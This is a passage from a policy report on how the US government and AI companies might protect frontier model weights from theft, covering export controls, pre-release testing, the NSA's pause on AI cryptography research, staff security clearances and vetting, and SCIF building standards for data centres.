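The letter also unsettled companies that had not received one. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models, but the industry had persuaded them to leave this out of an executive order that the president signed on 2 June. The letter revived the fear of such a ban. The settlement covered only the two models, so the department could act similarly against any company's next model. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* points out that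 neither the order nor NSPM-11 had mentioned export controls. Even companies that had read both documents closely would therefore have had no warning.

Export controls are a poor defence against spying because they forbid owners to transfer technology, but spies take it without the owner's consent. The controls could make distillation harder, but the firms that American agencies accused in September already used intermediaries to hide their locations. Nor did the controls make the weights harder to steal. They do give officials leverage, because a company whose best products are off the market will negotiate quickly. Officials could use that leverage to obtain better security, but a company cannot build a safer data centre in 18 days.

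### Licensing in practice

The June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary framework under which developers work with the government before they release a frontier model widely (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). By late August the framework was running and the NSA had a key role in it, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

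*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) argues that this amounts to a licensing system in practice. The order requests access to models up to 30 days before release and states that no licence is required. But ten days after the president signed it, the Commerce Department showed that it could force a company to withdraw a model. OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Companies that have seen this will be reluctant to release a model over officials' objections, even though no law requires their consent.

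In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported in December that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and he compared the NSA's scrutiny to "a secret regulatory regime". He does not name the models, so outsiders cannot check what officials objected to or how firmly. His account fits Conner's argument, and the Anthropic case alone shows that a refusal can harm a company. American companies face some of the pressure of licensing without the protections of an ordinary licensing system, which has published criteria and usually a way to appeal.

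It is uncertain whether the president could make the scheme compulsory. A legal analysis in Lawfare considered three laws that might allow it and quickly dismissed two, the main law on economic emergencies and the Communications Act of 1934. That left the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Even a clear power to test models before release would not let the government make companies protect them from theft. Enforcing that protection would require the government to inspect networks, buildings and staff procedures long before a model was ready.

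### The pause in code-breaking research

The government's most secretive intervention concerned encryption, the mathematics that keeps bank payments and private messages unreadable to outsiders. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that their AI systems were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind it. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the results and use them to break encryption.

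Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story that relies on two unnamed sources, adds that the NSA was considering permanent rules. Under these rules, people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, the agency would see any significant findings first, and companies would limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses in encryption. Anthropic had held back such research since October, and Google's had stopped in November. The NSA had shown its proposals to the companies, but Reuters could not establish whether they would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Clearance rules are common for private employees who do sensitive government work, but the government has rarely applied them to theoretical science.

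The NSA replied on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow this research. The reply is compatible with a pause in one field, and several news organisations reported pauses, so there was very probably a request of some kind. How far each company complied is less certain, since Reuters' sources said that all three had paused but VandeHei thought it unclear whether all had.

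OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role, calling code-breaking "a huge national security issue" and saying that the government should decide who sees such work and when. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign AI companies will do the research that Americans are not allowed to do. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Cryptographers also complained that leading American companies were at a standstill just when people most needed to know which encryption was weak. Some non-American cryptographers worried that the government would classify their work and forbid them to see it.

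One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Two months is about two thirds of that lead, or about a quarter of the seven to eight months that IAPS estimates. However, the United States gave up far less of its overall lead than either fraction, because the pause covered only one field and the companies kept building better models in the meantime.

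A pause protects research by leaving spies nothing new to steal, and it is quick and cheap to arrange. But it only works for research that a country can do without for a while. If officials asked companies to stop developing their main models for the same reason, they would give up the lead they were trying to protect.

### Binding security rules

A law could require every frontier company to meet the same security standard, which would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones. Mitch and colleagues studied how such requirements have worked elsewhere, using seven sets of American security rules in industries that included nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The federal agencies and industry groups behind these rules had all concluded that market forces alone would not produce enough security.

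The study found that such a system needs four things: a body with the authority, money and expertise to run it; clear requirements; a way to check whether companies meet them; and penalties or rewards that give companies a reason to comply. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common. Voluntary partnership provides only some of these, since agencies can offer expertise and rewards but have no common requirements to check companies against.

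Mitch and colleagues also recommend that rules require more of companies that pose greater risks and have more resources, and that the rule-maker consult those affected and work openly. They recommend this partly for the practical reason that companies are more likely to comply with rules they regard as legitimate.

Their strictest design for AI starts with an act of Congress and a new institute in the Commerce Department. A developer would register its model and assess its own risks. The institute would assign it to a tier, review its security plan and inspect its sites before approving the plan. The developer would then report incidents as they happened and risks every quarter. Government testers would try to break in, and the law would protect employees who reported failures. A company that did not comply would first have to submit a plan to correct the problem. After that it could face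 rising penalties, public disclosure and eventually an order to suspend operations.

Mitch and colleagues give this design their highest rating for security and compliance and their worst for the burden on industry. They think it has the best chance of enforcing defences against hostile states. But nobody has tried it on AI companies, and the ratings rely on analogies with older industries, where technology changes much more slowly. Rules about locks and fences at a chemical plant can stay the same for decades, but the next generation of chips may make a rule about AI servers out of date. Requirements that specify a result, such as a limit on how quickly data may leave a network, would probably last longer than those that specify equipment.

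The main weakness of this route is that it is slow. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would give federal scientists and security agencies six months to publish a scale of AI hazards and the safeguards for each level, modeled on how the United States grades nuclear sites and biological laboratories. Those six months cover only writing the standard and an implementation plan. Congress would have to act beforehand to make the standard binding, and companies would need time afterwards to comply. The drafting could start earlier, however, and the SL5 Task Force's draft already provides some of the material.

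A president can also act without a new law. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) propose measures for the president to take, arguing that the security of frontier companies is a national responsibility and should not remain a private business decision. A president can act faster than Congress and direct every agency at once, but cannot create new fines or raise new money, and a successor can cancel the measures as easily as President Trump cancelled the Biden memorandum. Presidential action therefore seems best for starting work, with a law to follow for anything that companies must rely on for many years.

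### Government-owned facilities

A government that owns the building can set security rules as the landlord. It can decide who enters, what equipment comes in and how data leaves, without first persuading a court that it may regulate private research. NSPM-11's roadmap moves toward this approach, but only for the agencies' own computing. IAPS, like Nevo, suggests starting with a small pilot, which would show what advanced protections cost and whether they are practical.

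Even if the government owned the site, a company would probably move its research there only under a contract or a legal duty, except in an emergency. The company would then depend heavily on the government as its landlord, which could delay an expansion or refuse to renew the lease during an unrelated dispute.

### Britain and China

Britain combines voluntary help with compulsory checks on ownership. The National Protective Security Authority, part of the domestic intelligence service MI5, advises businesses on how to resist foreign spies, and the government's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, an investor who wants to own more than a quarter of a company in certain sensitive fields, including AI, must notify the government and wait for approval. Ministers can block the deal or attach conditions. The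 United States also reviews foreign investments. Such checks can stop a hostile state from getting technology by buying into a company, but they don't protect against spies among the company's staff.

China has chosen export controls. On 16 October 2026 it proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public would be exempt. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

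The Chinese draft is narrower than the American letter. It restricts copies of the technology that leave the country but not online access, so foreign customers would not lose a service overnight, though they could still use it for distillation. China's government published the list as a draft, which gave companies time to object and prepare, while Anthropic found out when the letter arrived. The draft is still an export control, so it has the same weakness against thieves, who don't apply for licences.

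### When protection becomes control

Some critics worry mainly about the power these measures give officials. A company that relies on the government for intelligence, vetted staff and a secure site may find it hard to refuse the government's other demands. Officials could threaten to withdraw protection if the company refuses to build a weapon or its executives criticise the president.

Under NSPM-11, when an agency ends a company's contracts for acting against the memorandum's policies, the agency head may allow exceptions for up to a year, and "threat intelligence sharing" is one of the examples given. Where such sharing depends on a contract, a company that loses its contracts in a dispute over how the Pentagon may use its model could stop receiving warnings about foreign spies unless the agency head grants an exception. The agency reports each exception to two White House advisers, but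 the memorandum does not require it to tell Congress. The memorandum also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

In a related criticism, Heath (2026) argues in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the June executive order rests on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass the ordinary process of making rules and holding officials to account. The testing framework that followed is not public, and only the participating companies know its details. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the technology industry, said that if companies were building or testing harmful capabilities that governments then used, "we wouldn't know".

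The NSA's several roles add to the concern. It is supposed to help companies find their weaknesses, but it also tests their models before release and was considering rules for some of their research. An engineer who admits a flaw to NSA staff who are there to help may also be informing a future regulator. Companies would then have a reason to hide the problems they most need help with.

The case for secrecy is serious, because a public notice explaining which encryption an AI system had nearly broken would help attackers. Despite his comparison with a secret regime, VandeHei thought the government's handling of the encryption problem looked like "smart, proactive thinking". If, as he argues, the NSA is the only federal agency with enough skilled people to test the most advanced models, keeping it out would make the tests worse.

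But officials can keep a threat secret and still publish the rules. They could say which models a testing scheme covers, how long a review may take, the grounds for a delay and who hears an appeal, without revealing anything about a particular model. The government already publishes the rules for granting security clearances while keeping secret what cleared people read. Keeping the June framework secret is therefore harder to defend than withholding the code-breaking results.

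Several proposals for binding rules include safeguards. Mitch and colleagues would put enforcement in the Commerce Department, so the NSA could keep helping companies without also punishing them. They would also protect whistleblowers, who may be the only check on work that outsiders cannot see. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes independent examiners inside the companies, as the United States already has at large banks and nuclear plants. Examiners who work beside a company's staff for years can come to share their outlook. They also address only half of the objection, because they check the company rather than the officials.

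Courts and Congress would have to check the officials. A law could let a company challenge an order before a judge with access to secret evidence, and could bar agencies from withdrawing security help over an unrelated dispute. It could also make emergency orders, such as the letter to Anthropic, expire after 30 days unless the department justified them to such a judge. Officials could still act within a day, but they could not keep a model off the market for months on their own authority.

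## Vetting and clearing the people

Whichever legal route a government takes, someone has to decide which employees may work with the most sensitive technology, because an isolated network does not protect model weights from an engineer whose job is to use that network. The United States has vetted people for secret work for decades, but its system serves federal agencies and their contractors, and most AI research falls outside it.

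### How an American clearance works

People cannot apply for a clearance on their own. A federal agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor the application, according to USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained*, a guide for government contractors.

The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86 (SF-86). Applicants must list their homes and jobs over the past ten years and give details of foreign relatives and contacts, travel, debts, drug use and any criminal record. Lying on the form is a federal crime, so prosecutors can sometimes charge a suspected spy even when they cannot prove the spying.

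The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most investigations. Each position has a tier that determines what data investigators collect, according to the government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet*. For a Secret clearance, they mostly check records, such as credit reports and police files. For Top Secret, they also interview the applicant and people who know them, such as colleagues and neighbours.

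Officials then read the file and decide whether to trust the person, a step called adjudication. They follow a directive, SEAD-4, with 13 guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, money, drugs, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. A problem in one area doesn't always disqualify the applicant. For example, someone who ran up debts after losing a job and is now repaying them may still get a clearance. But adjudicators must resolve any remaining doubt against the applicant. Foreign influence is probably the hardest guideline for AI researchers, many of whom have family abroad. Adjudicators consider whether another government could pressure the applicant through relatives, property or business in its country.

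After approval, people undergo continuous vetting, in which automated checks look for new information, such as an arrest, and alert officials. Under the old system, a cleared employee might have dealt with the vetters only once every five years. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reports that continuous vetting now covers roughly 984,000 people in industry. The number of pending investigations into these alerts tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. Contractors complained to DCSA that an unresolved alert can stop a cleared employee from moving to a new project, and that nobody can tell them how long it will take to resolve.

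### How long it takes

The table gives DCSA's latest averages for employees of private contractors, as ClearanceJobs reported them.

| Step | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

A new employee waits about six and a half months for a Secret clearance and eight for Top Secret. The government's targets are 40 and 75 days. Adjudication takes longer than the investigation at both levels, so hiring more investigators alone would not meet the targets.

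Other official figures are lower. For the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* gives government-wide averages of 92 days for Secret and 205 for Top Secret, leaving out the slowest tenth of cases. ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) explains that these averages are a poor guide for contractors because they include a very large number of military recruits. For contractors alone, ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) reports that the fastest 90 per cent of cases that quarter took 156 days for Secret and 227 for Top Secret. The newer average of 243 days includes the slow cases, so the rise from 227 does not show that the process has slowed.

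None of these figures is very precise. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that 86 per cent of agencies' data on vetting times was inaccurate and a third of it was off by more than 20 per cent, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide from a job board. An AI company should plan on eight months for Top Secret and expect some employees to wait more than a year. The wait may get longer, because DCSA's pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to over 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year.

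People can start work sooner in two ways. An agency can make a preliminary determination, which allows a person to begin after a few quick checks while the full investigation continues. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 per cent of people undergoing vetting do not have to wait for the final decision, though this figure includes many less sensitive jobs and the data are incomplete. A company can also hire people who already have clearances. Within the Pentagon, DCSA takes about two days to authorise a vetted person's transfer to a new organisation. But few people with clearances know how to train a frontier model, so this works better for hiring guards and network administrators than for hiring researchers.

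### Why a company cannot simply apply for its staff

A company needs its own security clearance before it can sponsor people for theirs, according to ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Frequently Asked Questions*. To get one, the company needs a sponsor, usually an agency with a classified contract to offer. It must also appoint a security officer and satisfy the government that foreign owners do not control it.

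A contractor can sponsor clearances only for employees who need classified information for their work. American rules forbid contractors to build up a reserve of cleared staff for possible later use. Frontier models are not ordinarily classified, so training them gives a researcher no grounds for a clearance. The NSA's proposed clearances for cryptography work would face the same problem unless the government classified some of the research or changed the rules.

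An agency could supply the grounds for clearance through a contract. If it asked a company to adapt a model for intelligence work, for example, the engineers on that project would qualify, but most of their colleagues would not. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for formal government sponsorship of clearances at AI companies and a pool of trained security officers to handle the process. It also recommends that companies design their own clearance-like systems for work outside classified programmes.

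### Five private sensitivity levels

Under the SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, a company assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, depending on the position's access to protected models and critical security systems. The levels range from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate jobs, to SenL-5, for custodians of the weights. The company reviews each position every year.

Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the government's. The company checks the answers against sources it can lawfully use.

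| Level | Added vetting | Monitoring | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | None; rescreening every 18 months | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-2 | None | As for SenL-1 | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | None | Closer than SenL-2 | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and referees | Closer than SenL-3 | Two-person approval; giving notice of travel |
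| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4; rescreening every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of work in restricted systems | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

Critical operations on protected models, such as moving the weights, need approval from two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone. Suppose two of a company's 50 custodians spy for a foreign service. A randomly chosen custodian would be a spy one time in 25, but a randomly chosen pair would both be spies only one time in 1,225. The protection is weaker if the spies can choose when they work together, which is why the federal guidance behind the draft suggests rotating the duty. A spy might also trick an honest colleague into approving a request that looks routine.

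The rules for buildings may force companies to give SenL-5, the highest level, to far more people than the custodians. Anyone without SenL-5, including SenL-4 staff, needs a SenL-5 escort at all times in the protected areas, and even SenL-5 staff must have a second authorised person present. Researchers would do their daily work on the protected network, which they can access only from inside those areas. A company would therefore have to give most of its researchers SenL-5 or employ a great many escorts, and the draft does not resolve this problem.

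### Why private vetting may not be enough

Thiergart and colleagues call their levels the strongest feasible private approximation of a government clearance, but leave open whether that is strong enough for SL5. A company's investigators don't have counterintelligence files, so they have to rely on sources that are poor at exposing a trained agent. An intelligence service can choose a recruit with no criminal record or debts, or give a recruit a cover story and referees who will support it. Lying to an employer usually risks dismissal rather than prison, so a company's form deters lying less than the government's does.

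Companies would find it especially hard to vet people who have lived abroad, because records differ between countries and some governments will not cooperate. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided what screening would be equivalent for non-citizens and overseas offices. They suggest companies may need classified contracts, an arrangement for sharing information with the government, or new legal powers. Two-person approval partly makes up for uncertain vetting by limiting what a spy who passes it can do alone.

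Government vetting can also miss spies. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow for nine years, held a clearance throughout and passed two lie-detector tests. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk from insiders and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch. But government vetters can at least recognise an agent whom another investigation has already identified.

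### Foreign staff and the export rules

Only US citizens can receive security clearances. A non-citizen in a private job can at most receive a "limited access authorization", a category in a Department of Defense directive on industrial security. It does not cover Top Secret information, and the government grants it only for rare skills that it cannot find among citizens.

This matters a great deal in AI because roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to a count by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The figure includes people who have since become American citizens, so the share who could not get a clearance is smaller. AI companies do not publish their staff's nationalities.

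Export law applies to foreign staff even when nothing is classified. The law treats a release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country of nationality, which is called a deemed export. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled source code to a Chinese colleague on a work visa, that counts as an export to China. Permanent residents and refugees are not foreign persons under these rules, but they still cannot get an ordinary clearance.

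Most AI work involves no controlled technology, but a model can produce some on request, a problem most other industries do not have. For instance, a company may test before release whether a model can help design a chemical weapon, and the model's answers may contain information that the tester is not legally allowed to see. Just Security therefore recommends that companies log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, whereas other industries usually log only who opened which file.

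Chip makers, aerospace firms and universities have handled deemed exports for decades with technology control plans. A plan is a written procedure that says who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department expects it to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security suggests three depths of screening for AI companies:

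- Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of official lists of restricted people.
- Staff who query unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would also undergo a review of their travel, business ties and continuing contacts in countries of concern.
- The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire, and the company would judge them by guidelines adapted from SEAD-4 and continue to vet them.

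A plan does not replace a licence where the law requires one. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials use to judge how likely the technology is to reach someone who should not have it. The company must keep the employee away from the controlled work until officials decide. Nationals of some partner countries do not need a licence for certain technology, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Military technology is subject to stricter rules, under which the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. They might therefore be unable to take part in some weapons-related tests, though they might still be able to work with the model.

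### Limits in employment law

California, where most frontier companies have their headquarters, gives job applicants rights over background checks. If an employer hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant's character or way of life, the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires the employer to tell the applicant the nature and scope of the inquiry. The applicant must agree in writing and can ask for a copy of the report. These rules protect people from losing jobs over gossip or mistaken identity. But a real agent who obtained a report on their suspected ties to an intelligence service would learn what the investigators know. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence.

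Just Security proposes two ways around this. The government could do the sensitive part of the check, keep the evidence and give the company only a recommendation. That would fit the vetting help NSPM-11 offers. Or Congress could override the state's procedures for a narrow set of AI jobs. Either way, an innocent applicant might lose a job over evidence they can't see, so there should be some form of independent appeal. People denied a government clearance can already contest the decision.

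American employers generally may not prefer citizens over permanent residents and refugees unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A company that chose on its own to staff its most sensitive team only with citizens could face a discrimination claim. State privacy laws may also restrict monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues list California's rules on personal data and Illinois' rules on biometric data as unresolved problems for their system.

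### Exclusion or graded access

Some officials have wanted to keep all foreign staff away from the most advanced models. There is a real security argument for this, because a foreign government can threaten an employee's relatives who still live in its territory, and Chinese law obliges citizens to support the state's intelligence work. American investigators also cannot simply request police records from China when they check someone's background. A ban is simpler to enforce than individual judgements, which an overworked security office may get wrong.

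The main objection is the potential loss of talent. MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, cited by Just Security, found that 38 per cent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. The tracker also found that 72 per cent of AI researchers educated in China now work at American institutions. China recruits scientists through state programmes such as Qiming and would welcome many of these researchers.

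These figures measure how much American research depends on foreigners, but not how many would leave if they lost access. After the Commerce Department's letter of June 2026, Anthropic cut off its foreign staff from two models for 18 days, which was too short to reveal much about how losing access affects career decisions.

A stronger objection is that exclusion could spread the knowledge it is supposed to protect. A researcher who has worked at a frontier company for five years knows many of its methods. If a new rule ends that person's career there, a foreign competitor may hire them. A nondisclosure agreement is hard to enforce in another country, and even an enforceable one would not remove what the researcher has learned. Exclusion would also miss citizens, whom foreign intelligence services can bribe or blackmail.

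Graded access is therefore better for most positions. However, it relies on vetting where vetting is least reliable, and it protects the weights better than it protects research insights, which colleagues pass on in conversation. For the few people who could copy the weights, a government might reasonably require citizenship or many years of residence. Britain generally relies on residence. Nationality does not bar most people from a British clearance, but applicants for the highest level normally need ten years in the country, which gives investigators a history to check.

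### What vetting would have caught in two cases

The Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* describes how Leon Ding, a former Google engineer who was later convicted, moved stolen files to a personal account while secretly working for two technology companies in China. According to the indictment, Ding joined Google in 2019 and did not start copying files until May 2022.

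A check at hiring would probably have found nothing, since Ding's business ties came later. Controls after hiring had a better chance. At SenL-3, Ding would have had to report foreign contacts and ask permission for other work. Someone planning a theft would probably not do so truthfully, but business records and travel patterns might have exposed the lie. According to the indictment, another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in December 2023, which made it look as if Ding was at work there during a trip to China. Comparing badge scans with the location of Ding's logins might have revealed this, but the files had been taken months earlier. A limit on copying to personal accounts would have worked sooner, without requiring anyone to judge Ding's loyalty.

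The other case is unproven. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. In October the FBI arrested a Saudi engineer, who had joined the company in July 2025, on suspicion of hiding it there. The complaint, as summarised in Kanchwala's *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (2026), alleges that the engineer had no authority to enter the room and had used a workplace tool to ask where executives met. 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) reports that the engineer worked on the product team and pleaded not guilty on 6 November to a single charge of intercepting spoken communications.

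Prosecutors also allege that the engineer exchanged frequent messages during 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted the engineer to return for a job on an AI project (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), citing a WIRED report). These allegations do not amount to evidence of spying for Saudi Arabia. On 24 November a judge cited insufficient evidence of such spying and allowed release on a $1 million bond (The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence for the theory of trade-secret theft, and prosecutors replied that their investigation was not finished (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026) quotes both filings).

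If the allegations are true, a questionnaire might have revealed the royal contact, provided that the contact began before July 2025 and the engineer disclosed it. But a job offer from an engineer's home country is a weak warning sign, since states and companies everywhere are trying to hire AI engineers. The sensitivity levels might not have helped either, because they depend on a position's official access. A product engineer could well be at SenL-1 or SenL-2, where staff do not have to report foreign contacts. A lock on the conference room that admitted only people with business there would have been more useful.

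In both cases, vetting after hiring would have been the most likely to help, but it would have worked best alongside ordinary limits on where people can go and what they can copy.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has 600 people in sensitive roles and 40 per cent of them are not citizens. That makes 360 citizens and 240 non-citizens. The example rests on these assumptions:

- An agency has already agreed to sponsor the citizens for Top Secret, and the company has its own clearance.
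- The company submits 120 applications a month, and each takes the current average of 243 days.
- One person in ten, in every group, withdraws or fails the vetting.
- Half of the non-citizens are permanent residents. Of the other 120, who have work visas, 30 need an export licence, which takes four months.
- Private vetting takes four interviews per person, and the company's ten interviewers complete 60 interviews a week.

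| Group | People | Arrangement | When they can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 324 | Top Secret clearance | 8 to 10 months |
| Permanent residents | 108 | Private vetting | Within 5 months |
| Visa holders who need no licence | 81 | Private vetting and a technology control plan | Within 5 months |
| Visa holders who need a licence | 27 | The same, plus one licence each | Within 5 months |
| People who withdraw or fail | 60 | Less sensitive work | Not on this team |

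The company submits the last of the citizens' applications after 60 days, so an average case in that group ends on day 303. Some people could start work sooner if the government temporarily accepts private vetting. The company could begin with the 100 people it needs most, 60 of them citizens. Their 400 interviews would take about seven weeks, after which about 90 people could start. Interviewing the other 200 non-citizens would take about 13 more weeks. After about 20 weeks, 270 people would be at work, and the remaining citizens would join as their clearances came through. By the tenth month the team would have roughly 540 people, apart from those whose cases ran late.

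If the government insisted on a clearance for everybody, the team would shrink to 324 people, just over half of the original staff, and nobody could start for eight months. Preliminary determinations would let some people start sooner. By the end of fiscal year 2028, the government wants to make most of these determinations for high-risk positions within 45 days. At that speed, 288 people could start within 15 weeks if four in five citizens received a preliminary determination. This would not help the non-citizens. If the company brought in the 216 suitable non-citizens under escort, with one cleared colleague for every four of them, 54 people would work full-time as escorts.

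The assumption about sponsorship matters most, because any wait for sponsorship would add to these times. DCSA's capacity is a smaller concern, because the company's 360 applications would increase the number of pending investigations by about a quarter of one per cent, and five such companies would increase it by little more than one per cent. The government could process these applications first without delaying other applicants much.

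## Building the secure facilities

Besides vetting the people it lets in, a company needs a building that protects against everyone else, including a spy in a van across the street. The United States has detailed rules for such buildings, and the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues borrows heavily from them. But officials wrote those rules for rooms where people read and discuss intelligence, whereas a frontier AI company mainly needs to protect halls full of computers.

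### What ICD 705 demands

Sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs) are the only places where anyone may process or store compartmented American intelligence, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued a directive on them in 2010, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (ICD 705). The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the practical detail, down to the spacing of the screws.

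A SCIF has to be a continuous enclosure. The floor and ceiling must be as strong as the walls, because an intruder could otherwise lift a ceiling tile and climb over the wall. The suggested standard wall has three layers of wallboard on steel or wooden studs, with sound-absorbing filling between the studs and sealant along the top and bottom. Builders finish and paint it from the true floor to the true ceiling, including any part above a suspended ceiling, so that new holes are easier to spot. If secret material is left out in the room and nothing outside protects it, they add steel mesh or plywood to resist forced entry. A SCIF has only one main door and as few pipes and ducts as possible.

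The enclosure must also keep sound in. Adamo Security, which builds SCIFs, says the outer walls need a sound rating of at least 45, or 50 if people use speakerphones or video calls. The rating is roughly the number of decibels by which a wall reduces speech, so a wall rated 45 lets through about one thirty-thousandth of the sound energy.

Computers leak information in less obvious ways. Changing currents in a cable give off faint radio waves, and a sensitive receiver nearby may be able to reconstruct the data from them. A machine's power consumption also varies with its work, so somebody measuring the supply line can learn something about what the machine is doing. The American standards against such leaks are called TEMPEST. A certified specialist reviews the plans for each SCIF and recommends protections, which the builders should include in the design from the start. Brown, Ramirez and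 Bonham (2026), in *Concept to Clearance*, a presentation by architects at the engineering firm AECOM, list the usual ones:

- metal shielding, with waveguides where air has to pass through it (narrow metal channels that admit air but block radio waves)
- filters on the power lines
- grounding
- non-conductive sections in metal pipes, which could otherwise carry signals out of the room
- separation between "red" equipment, which handles readable secrets, and "black" equipment, which handles encrypted or harmless data

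Shielding does little good if someone carries a transmitter inside. Thiergart and colleagues would therefore ban all wireless devices from the protected areas, along with cameras, microphones and video conferencing. Every entrance would have a vestibule with two interlocking doors and sensors that detect a second person slipping in behind the first.

Walls only delay an intruder, so the rules also cover alarms. Guards must respond within 15 minutes if the secret material is locked in approved safes, and within 5 minutes if it is not. If the facility is inside another barrier, such as a fenced compound or a guarded building, the accrediting official may allow 15 minutes in both cases. A data centre cannot keep thousands of running servers in safes, so it would normally have to meet the five-minute limit. Many data centres are far from the nearest police station, so they would need their own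 guards on site day and night.

### When the room is a data centre

A frontier data centre draws hundreds of megawatts of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat. Removing 300 megawatts of heat with water that warms by 10°C takes about seven tonnes per second. The water pipes have to pass through a shielded enclosure that should have as few openings as possible, and each pipe needs a non-conductive section. The power lines need filters that can handle very large currents. Thiergart and colleagues also want a second layer of shielding around the racks that process the most sensitive models.

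Hardware in a large data centre fails all the time, so technicians constantly come and go. Escorting them would be a permanent job, whereas repairers visit an office SCIF only occasionally. Parts that have held model weights also can't simply go back to the manufacturer.

The secure building is probably a minor part of the cost. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* puts the average cost of a SCIF at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. At that rate, a building of 500,000 square feet would cost $175 million to $500 million. Shielding a data hall is presumably more expensive than shielding an office, but even several times this sum would be small compared with the tens of billions of dollars in Nevo's estimate for full-scale SL5 data centres.

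No finished standard exists for a secure building of this kind. Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 may require an updated ICD 705 with additional rules for AI data centres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats centres for training frontier models as a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value. In July, NIST, the federal standards institute, published a first draft on the subject, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which builds on experience with supercomputers and offers basic recommendations. The draft responds to the White House's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

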